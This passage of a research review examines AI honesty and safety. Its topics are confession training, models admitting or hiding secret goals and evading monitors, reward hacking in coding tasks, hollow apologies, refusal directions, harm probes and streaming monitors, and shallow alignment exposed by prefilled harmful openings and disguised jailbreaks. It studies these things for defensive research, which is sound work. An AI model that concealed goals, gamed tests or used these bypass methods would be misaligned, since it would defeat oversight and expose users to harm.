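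But cheating also earns an extra point when the model can't pass honestly, so the model still has a reason to cheat even though the honesty reward removes a reason to hide it. Developers could subtract points for whatever the model confesses, but that would give it a reason to hide cheating again. It would be safer to use confessions to find and fix the tests that reward cheating.

*Split Personality Training* separates admission from behaviour completely. Its honest reports come from a small set of added weights, which the software switches off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reports therefore cannot make the main answer worse or safer. OpenAI's method trains the same weights that write the answer, so it could in principle do either.

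### Teaching a model to admit hidden goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes also changes its behaviour in more serious cases. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model answered wrongly, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

They then gave the model long tasks with a second goal and told it to keep that goal secret. In one task it organised a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and when it had no such goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1 per cent of the time. Its answers revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the goal's details, depending on the task.

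However, fine-tuning changed the model's answers under questioning but not how often it completed its hidden goals or evaded a monitoring model, which stayed about the same. This is good evidence that admission and prevention are separate skills, at least for this model.

Even when questioning is accurate, most confessions can be false if misbehaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 has a hidden goal, and questioning draws admissions from 98 per cent of those runs and false admissions from 1 per cent of the others, only about 9 per cent of admissions are true ($0.00098/(0.00098+0.00999) \approx 0.09$). Investigators would still have far fewer runs to check, about 11 in every 1,000.

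The training worked much less well when the model learned to admit mistakes that it had not been trained to make. It also mostly failed to make the model honest about hidden goals when it used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, because the correct verdict on those answers contradicted what the model believed. A confession may therefore help little when a model doesn't realise that it has caused harm.

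It is also unclear how much of the effect was honesty. The model was instructed to keep its goal secret, so admitting it meant disobeying. After fine-tuning, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues think this drop probably contributed to the admissions but was not their main cause. They also caution that a goal learned in training may be harder to draw out than one written in the prompt.

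### Admission can change by accident

Later training can disrupt a model's tendency to admit failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, first taught a small model to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and ignored the reports. They ran this second stage 20 times, changing only the random seed.

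The finished models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Changing only how the hardware grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, produced admission rates from 19 to 85 per cent. A developer who checked only the number of correct answers would miss this variation in admissions.

After reinforcement learning, the models admitted failure 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 68 per cent at the start, so the training did not consistently teach concealment. The reward did not control the reports. Feng and colleagues saw the same with a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When training gave no rule for using it, its frequency varied from 0 to 90 per cent between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly by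 the end of training.

This supports the decision to reward confessions directly. Feng and colleagues tried another remedy, which penalized the model for drifting from its starting version, but only on failed answers in the correct format. The penalty made admission rates much more consistent. Small models solved somewhat fewer puzzles with it, while the larger models, with 7 billion parameters, solved slightly more.

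### Self-criticism that stays in memory

Words written after a failure can change the next attempt if the model reads them. *Reflexion* (2023) turned this into a method for agents. After each attempt, the agent receives a score or a verdict of success or failure, and writes a summary of what went wrong. The software adds the summary to the model's input for the next attempt. In a simulated household, for example, the agent might write that it had wasted time on the kitchen drawers and should try the cabinet first.

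Over 12 rounds, this raised success on household tasks by 22 percentage points compared with strong existing methods. It also brought gains of 20 per cent on questions that require several steps of reasoning and up to 11 per cent on programming problems. None of this required any training. *Reflexion* treats the agent's policy as the combination of its memory and its weights, which in the notation for a single answer is

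$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$$

where $m$ is the stored self-criticism. If the software deletes the note, the model goes back to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, exactly the policy it had before the failure. This is functional remorse for as long as the note remains in the input.

Remembering misconduct does not always reduce it, though. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of text games that contained a way to cheat, and kept the earlier games in each model's context. Three models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once a model had used it, it was almost certain to use it again. The earlier games showed the model a method that worked and apparently nothing that discouraged using it. So a note about past harm has to give the model a reason or a way to act differently.

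A released model without memory does not improve its conduct over time. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 versions of six model families 60 attempts each at programming tasks that invited cheating. Every attempt started afresh, and the models cheated in 64 per cent of them. The odds of cheating fell by about 71 per cent with each later year of release. Ozer and colleagues stress that these are differences between separate systems. The population improved because developers replaced some models with better ones, while one family cheated at high rates in every version.

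### Apologies between agents

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined what models do after apologising. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of their experiment, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

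The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 by having two copies of the same model play each other. They told both copies how the previous round had gone, and each copy decided whether to apologise. Each then saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next move.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude was less consistent, and sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated. When the agents knew only the latest result, Mistral always apologised if one player had exploited the other, whether it was the exploiter or the victim. It sent the same message in two published examples, one from each role: "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation."

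The apologies were also poor predictors of the models' next moves. After defecting alone and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96 per cent of the time and Gemini 99 per cent. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time when it apologised and 41 per cent when it did not. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49 per cent) than when it did not (94 per cent).

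In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. People tend to see a costly apology as more sincere, so payment might be a better sign of what comes next. The results after an agent had defected alone were mixed:

| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment | Cooperated after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 |
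| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 5 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 18 of 30 |

Mistral paid every time and still defected in 12 of the next 30 rounds. It was also the only model to pay after both players had defected, and it then cooperated just 30 per cent of the time. No model paid after a round in which it had cooperated.

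These figures cannot show that apologising or transferring points changed behaviour, because the models chose when to do so. A model might apologise mainly in situations where it was going to cooperate anyway. The researchers also supplied the earlier moves, so the agents had not made those moves themselves, and the game ended before the transferred points could affect a later payoff. Some of the mismatches may also be due to confusion. In several messages, Claude and Mistral proposed cooperating by choosing the option that meant defection.

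### An apology without a change of policy

A model can learn to apologise in the same way that it learns any other text. If apologies usually follow complaints in its training examples, or if people prefer apologetic replies, training makes the model more likely to apologise after a complaint. This training doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of the mistake that caused the complaint.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged answers from 14 models with objections such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 replies. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those still kept the original claim. Since the models kept their claim in 65 per cent of all replies, they must have kept it in about 68 per cent of replies without an apology. An apology therefore made a change of position only slightly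 more likely. Keeping the claim was often correct, because the researchers objected to both right and wrong answers, but a user could not tell from the apology whether the model had changed its answer.

A direct test of functional remorse would measure how often a model repeats a harm. Researchers would choose a task in which the model sometimes causes a particular harm, such as overwriting a file it was told to keep. They would let it fail, ask for an apology, and then run the same task many times with and without that apology in memory. A model with functional remorse would repeat the harm less often when the apology was in memory.

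An apology usually mentions what went wrong, and that information alone might prevent a repeat, so the test also needs runs where the memory contains a plain record of the failure with no words of regret. Suppose the model overwrites the file in 40 per cent of runs with an empty memory, 30 per cent with the plain record, and 30 per cent with the record and the apology. These results would show that the record helped and that adding the apology made no difference. If the last figure were 15 per cent, the apology itself would have had an effect.

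The researchers would have to assign the memories at random, so that the situations in which a model chooses to apologise do not distort the comparison. Reliably detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent would take about 350 runs in each condition. They should also include harmless tasks, since a model could avoid repeating the harm by refusing to touch any file.

The game experiment comes close to this design. In one part, Ufeoshi and colleagues told the agents whether each of them had apologised in an earlier round, and varied this information. They used it mainly to predict whether the agents would apologise again. After defecting alone, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised before, and 23 per cent if only Claude had. The same design could measure whether an earlier apology makes another defection less likely.

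## Does a model register harm before it writes?

To refuse one request and help with another, a model has to process the two differently before its first token. Otherwise, training could prevent harm only by making the model more cautious about everything. Some earlier experiments hint at such a difference. Before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would refuse. A model with a reset token once discarded its draft after writing only "Sure". Researchers can also look for the difference directly in the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt.

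### Reading hidden states

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, the next layer receives

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is what the layer gathers from this token and the ones before it, and $m$ is the result of further processing at this token alone. The state of the last prompt token can therefore carry information about the whole prompt. The model computes the probabilities of its first output token from this state, so anything researchers find there was present before the model began its answer.

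The simplest probe multiplies each number in such a state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To train a probe for refusal, researchers run the model on many prompts and save the hidden state of each prompt's last token. After the model answers, they label each answer as a refusal or not. Then they adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the prompts that led to refusals and low for the others. The language model stays the same. They judge the probe by how well it works on new prompts.

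Researchers can also compute a direction for harm in the same way as a persona vector, from the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

If states had only two numbers and the groups' averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), subtracting the second from the first would give the direction (2, 0), which shows that the averages differ only in the first number. A direction also allows a stronger test than a probe. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information, but the model may not use it. If researchers add the direction to a state and the answer changes, the direction must affect what the later layers compute.

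### Predicting an answer from its prompt

Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the last prompt token at the 18th layer of Llama 3.1 in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. A probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set on separate prompts so that at least 90 per cent of the predictions above it were right.

One probe predicted whether the model would refuse requests, some malicious and some benign. It made confident predictions for 83 per cent of them, and over 90 per cent of those predictions were right. Other behaviour was harder to predict with confidence. When the model had to decide whether a question was answerable, the probe made confident predictions for 44 per cent of the questions in one dataset and 15 per cent in another. When the model had to write in a strict data format, the probe made confident predictions of success or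 failure for a small share of prompts in two datasets and for none in a third.

The refusal result is good evidence that the decision to refuse or comply often exists before the model writes its answer, but the setting was favourable because Ashok and May's prompt already told the model to refuse malicious requests. The requests on which the probe gave no prediction may also include many of the borderline cases, where prevention is hardest.

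The signal appears late in the prompt. On one set of questions, probes that read tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, but accuracy jumped at the final tokens. In a comparison of model versions with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes worked better on the larger models.

Predictions were slightly less accurate when the model went on to write more (a correlation of about −0.06). A longer answer gives the model more chances to go in a direction that the prompt did not determine. Ashok and May similarly argue that if written reasoning influences the final answer at all, the outcome can't always be predicted from the prompt's hidden state.

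The later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* applies the method to prevention, using probes to predict when a manipulative prompt will get past the model's safety training. A warning system built on these probes cut successful attacks by 91 per cent without needing any output tokens.

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of the leading closed models, but they can ask those models to predict whether they will refuse a request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do this for 300 requests, then gave them the requests in a fresh conversation. The models' predictions distinguished refusals from compliance well, with sensitivity scores of 2.4 to 3.5. Such scores would mean about 88 to 96 per cent correct predictions if half the requests had led to refusals and the predictions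 had favoured neither outcome. Sensitivity fell substantially for requests near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

### One direction for refusal, or several

Predicting a refusal does not show what causes it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the cause in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer, for each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's instruction and mark the start of the model's turn. Each subtraction gave a direction, and for each model they kept the direction that best controlled refusal.

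Adding this direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. When the direction was removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Refusal in these models was therefore fragile, because it depended on a signal simple enough to switch on or off.

Later work complicates this account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to give professional advice, and to answer requests that are too vague. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0.

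Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose. The directions differed mainly in how the model declined, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. Removing the direction for safety refusals made those refusals rare, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

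For prevention, the directions' shared effect matters more than their number. Strengthening refusal makes a model decline more requests of every kind, as several kinds of safety training did in Ri and colleagues' experiments. To refuse the right requests, a model also needs a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the refusal direction may not be that signal. Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused, with harmless ones, which the models answered, so their subtraction could not separate harm from refusal.

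### Recognising harm and complying anyway

To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. The researchers checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those of harmful requests that the model refused or to those of harmless requests that it accepted. They compared the states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the instruction.

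| Request | Closest group at the end of the instruction | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Harmful | Accepted |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless | Refused |

At the end of the instruction, the model's hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse or comply. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether it was about to refuse or comply. So in many of the cases where the model complied with a harmful request, it had already represented the request as harmful.

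Subtracting averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot show that their effects differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should push the answer opposite ways. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, telling the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

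| Request described | Direction added | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | No |

Zhao and colleagues give these examples of the pattern they found. The last row is the most informative because adding the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No", which sounds like a refusal but in this test declares the bomb harmless. If the direction meant "this is harmful", the reply would have stayed "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction did change the verdict, which supports the causal claim that later layers use this signal when they judge harm. The test does not establish how much the signal contributes to ordinary refusals, because adding a direction can push a hidden state further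 than any real prompt would.

The harm signal was also more durable than refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models complied, but their representation of harm barely changed. The researchers used this representation to build a detector, which classifies a request by whether its hidden state is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They report that the detector identified 75 per cent of the persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

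Part of this signal seems to predate safety training. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* examined saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished model, and those from later stages had a much larger one. Prevention training may therefore start with a signal it can build on.

All this weakens the argument for relying on recovery because a model must write part of a harmful answer before it can register the harm. In many failures, the sign of harm was present earlier, but recognition did not lead to refusal. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues propose the same division between recognition and action, with one part of the hidden state for recognising harm and another for carrying out a refusal. If they are right, fixing some failures depends more on connecting these two parts better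 than on improving recognition.

### Training the two signals together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to build that connection in *HARC*. They first measured both signals during successful attacks with three kinds of manipulative prompt. One kind lowered only the refusal signal, another lowered the harm signal, and the third lowered both. With the first two, both signals became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to change its course. With the third, which disguises the request as a programming task, they stayed weaker even then. A model can therefore fail to register harm in the prompt and still register it in its own answer, so there is still a case for recovery.

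HARC is a fine-tuning method that raises both signals on harmful prompts. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same for refusal at the end of the prompt. The loss for a harmful prompt is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target value. With an invented target of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of $0 + 0.4$. Training then raises only the refusal signal, which is the missing one. For harmless prompts, the loss instead penalises any positive value of either signal. Chua and colleagues apply the same idea to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They also train the model on examples of refusals, and penalise it for changing its answers to harmless requests.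 The formula contains no term that makes one signal depend on the other, so any link between them has to form indirectly, through training on the same prompts.

They tested the method with four kinds of attack and two sets of harmless requests that tend to draw refusals, XSTest and CoCoNot. The results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were:

| Training | Successful attacks | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot |
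|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% |

The comparison with fine-tuning is the most useful because both methods used the same data. Fine-tuning on refusals made the model safer but much more likely to refuse harmless requests. HARC made it even safer, with over-refusal lower on one test and about the same on the other. On Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, HARC reduced the attack success rate from 63.2 to 13.3 per cent and lowered both over-refusal rates. Average scores on tests of general ability barely changed in either model.

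A version of HARC that trained only on the prompt's hidden states reduced successful attacks by about as much as the full method. This suggests that most of the benefit was available before the model wrote its first token. The full version refused the fewest harmless requests.

HARC can strengthen a harm signal only where one exists. On Llama, it reduced the success rate of attacks disguised as programming tasks only from 35 to 29 per cent, because the hidden states for those prompts looked much like those for harmless ones. Anyone who can change the model's weights can undo the training with modest fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew how the method worked.

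### A separate mechanism for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same weights to write harmful answers as it does to recognise harm. They scored every weight by how much it helped the model produce harmful answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

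The altered models produced far less harmful content, even when refusal was also disabled. They then often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer, but they could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Removing the weights behind refusal, by contrast, left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malicious software, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

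Harmful answers were much harder to separate from ordinary abilities in unaligned models. Orgad and colleagues followed one model through its training stages and found that, once it reached preference training, they could impair its harmful answers by more than the loss of refusal would explain. This suggests that feedback can reorganise how a model produces harm as well as teach it to refuse, which is encouraging for prevention.

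The method is not ready for use as a safeguard. The altered models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance. They also tended to refuse when asked to explain or detect harm, though they could still do both if the researchers started the reply for them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived.

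### Forecasting harm during the answer

If the prompt alone does not show whether an answer will be harmful, a monitor can keep reading hidden states as the model writes. *AERIC* (2026) describes one for conversations in which the harm is implicit, such as bad advice in a kind tone. The monitor has only 387 trained weights and uses states the model has already computed, so it adds 2.3 per cent to the time an answer takes. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model that checks text as it appears, added 79 per cent.

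The monitor combines three scores at every token:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The first, $f_t$, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. Its training labels mark the tokens shortly before the harm starts, whereas an ordinary classifier's labels mark the harmful text itself. The second, $c_t$, measures signs of a safe and supportive answer, so that emotional language alone does not raise an alarm. The third, $r_t$, measures how far the answer has drifted from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe answers. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the three. The monitor smooths out jumps by keeping a running score, $s_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,s_{t-1}$, and flags the answer when $s_t$ passes a threshold.

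The main accuracy figure is the chance that a random unsafe answer scores higher than a random safe one; guessing would give 50 per cent. On a set of everyday dialogues whose safety often depends on context, the monitor reached 71 per cent, against 68 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On a set of harmful advice, it reached 86 per cent against 82. But these figures use the running score at the end of each answer, and in a long answer the last ten tokens supply about 97 per cent of that score ($1 - 0.7^{10}$). They therefore show how well the monitor judges a nearly complete answer, and give little evidence of how well it forecasts harm. The first score, which was trained to forecast, reached only 68 per cent on the dialogues and 69 per cent on the harmful advice by itself.

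A second experiment is closer to a forecast. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 320 openly harmful requests and set the monitor's threshold to allow at most 10 per cent false alarms on separate calibration data. The monitor raised a flag within the first 8 tokens for 57.5 per cent of the requests and within 64 tokens for 64.4 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of those flags came in the first 8 tokens, which fits the evidence that much of the signal is in the prompt. For another model, Gemma, the figures were 34 and 47 per cent. These counts include every flagged answer, so some of the flags may have stopped a refusal.

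A monitor like this would raise too many false alarms to be used alone to stop conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, and the monitor flagged 64 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, only about one flag in 157 would be correct. It makes more sense as a first check that takes little compute. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes this way, ahead of slower classifiers that take more compute.

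### What hidden states cannot show

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may have learned some other difference between them. Researchers often take the two groups from different collections. Chua and colleagues, for example, computed their directions from a list of harmful instructions and a set of ordinary chat requests, which may also differ in length, topic and phrasing. A stricter test would use pairs with nearly the same words, such as "how to shoot a portrait of a neighbour" and "how to shoot a neighbour".

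The results of Zhao and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses probably sound dangerous, but at the end of the instruction their hidden states were closer to those of other harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. The programming disguise gives reason for concern, because changing the form of a request was enough to make its harm hard to detect.

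Some harm comes from the model's own mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Ashok and May's probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. *No Answer Needed*, however, found that probes could predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly on several sets of factual questions. They did less well where the answer required arithmetic or deeper reasoning. A model that has learned a false fact may process it just like a true one, so a probe would have no difference to detect.

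Other harm depends on facts that are not in the prompt. Two users might each ask for help writing a friendly message to find out when a colleague finishes work. One wants to plan a surprise party, and the other is stalking the colleague. If their prompts are identical, the model computes the same hidden states for both, so no probe of those states can tell the two users apart.

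## How far into an answer does safety training reach?

A model that recognises a harmful request may have learned only to open its answer with a refusal. If the answer opens differently, the training may have little effect on what follows. Researchers call this shallow alignment, because the training has mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. A model with deep alignment would still switch to refusing after a harmful opening.

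Shallow alignment can prevent harm, and its weakness appears only when the model doesn't begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal.

### A few words that make a base model safe

The best-known evidence comes from Llama-2 and Gemma, open models with about 7 billion parameters that are now several generations old. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used 330 harmful instructions to compare each model's safety-trained chat version with its base version, which had no safety training. Llama-2's chat version opened 96 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 50 harmful requests from another collection, and every refusal began with "I".

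Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with a refusal phrase, let the models continue, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2, harmful answers | Gemma, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions, with no supplied opening, gave harmful answers 0 and 2.1 per cent of the time. A five-word opening had therefore made the base models about as safe as full safety training did. The base models had not been trained to refuse, but they had learned in pretraining that in ordinary text such an apology rarely leads into instructions for a crime.

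So safety training could succeed by changing the opening and nothing else. To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues measured how much the two versions differed at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $h$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

The chat version diverged from the base version much more over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat version continued it largely as the base version would.

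The researchers also made Llama-2's chat version begin its answers with harmful text. It completed the answer harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time after 5 forced tokens, 51.5 per cent after 10 and 57.0 per cent after 40. Most of the loss of protection happened within the first 5 tokens, but the model still avoided harm in over 40 per cent of cases after 40.

### What an ordinary test misses

Suppose a shallow model begins a harmful answer to one harmful request in 1,000, and completes 95 per cent of the harmful answers it begins. Its overall rate of harm is

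$$0.001 \times 0.95 = 0.00095$$

or about 0.1 per cent. A deep model that begins harmful answers equally often but completes only 5 per cent of them has a rate of $0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.00005$, or one in 20,000.

Both models look safe in an ordinary test. A developer who sends 1,000 harmful requests should expect about one harmful answer from the shallow model, and has a 39 per cent chance of seeing none. But once an answer has begun harmfully, the shallow model has a 95 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer, and the deep model 5 per cent. If an unusual prompt raised the chance of a harmful opening to one half, the shallow model would give a harmful answer 47.5 per cent of the time and the deep model 2.5 per cent.

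Writing the opening of a harmful answer for the model directly measures how likely the model is to complete it. It does not measure how often such openings occur, so the resulting percentages are not estimates of harm in everyday use. But harmful openings can also arise by chance. Qi and colleagues sampled Llama-2's answers under varied randomness settings and obtained harmful answers to 54.9 per cent of the 330 instructions, without writing any part of an answer themselves.

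### Why the lesson stops early

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not write refusals that begin with half a page of harmful instructions, so the model never trains on one. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once produces no harmful openings, so it never receives a score for what it does after one. This is another case where the training signal fades as a harm becomes rare.

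In the example above, let $a$ be the probability of a harmful opening and $c$ the probability of completing it, and let each harmful answer score −1. With a step size of 1, the policy gradient lowers the log-odds of the opening by $a(1-a)c$ per sample on average, and the log-odds of completion by $ac(1-c)$. If $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.95$, these reductions are about 0.24 and 0.024, so training suppresses the opening ten times as strongly as the completion. By the time $a$ has fallen to 0.001, they are about 0.00095 and 0.00005, and there is hardly any signal left to make completion less likely.

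Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved a general version of this result. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of an answer given its first $t$ tokens. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where the covariance is over the choice of token $t$. If every available token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to training. Young calls the point after which harm is settled the "harm horizon", and concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment however well developers carry it out.

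That conclusion holds strictly only if the model never changes course partway through an answer. The signal for completion is exactly zero when $c = 1$, but weak and nonzero when $c = 0.95$. Young also treats the measure of harm as fixed and known, whereas a real reward model makes errors that could add a spurious signal at later positions.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation of this problem that covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO as well as reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so $p$ is high for the later tokens and training on them changes the model little.

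Their theorem assumes that, after some position, the base model gives every correct token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$. The contribution of later tokens to learning is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which is 0.14 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, using refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5 on average. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction.

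They describe the measurements as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable. That is a fair defence, because some of what remains to learn at later positions is probably wording that doesn't affect safety. But a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, so moderate learning at each one could add up. The measurements support the direction of the argument much better than they support near-zero learning.

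Seven months earlier, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argued that the model still has more to learn at later positions, but the training signal there is too weak for it to do so fully, because late tokens influence fewer predictions than early ones.

To find the unfinished parts, they counted "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Harmful contexts had more of these than harmless ones, about 45 compared with 30 at the first positions and 35 compared with 25 later. This is weak evidence, because any two models that differ must have such tokens (probabilities sum to 1), and most of the ones they found were punctuation and formatting. The count was also highest at the start, where training should have been most complete.

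In a second, more convincing experiment, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of these tokens while Llama-3.1 was writing, in proportion to the difference between the two models. When they forced the first four tokens of an answer, the method cut harmful completions from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, with little change on most tests of general ability. The method only amplifies differences that safety training had already made, so the training must have had some useful effect beyond the opening, which suggests that its signal there is weak rather than absent.

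The training data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens.

### Training on answers that turn back

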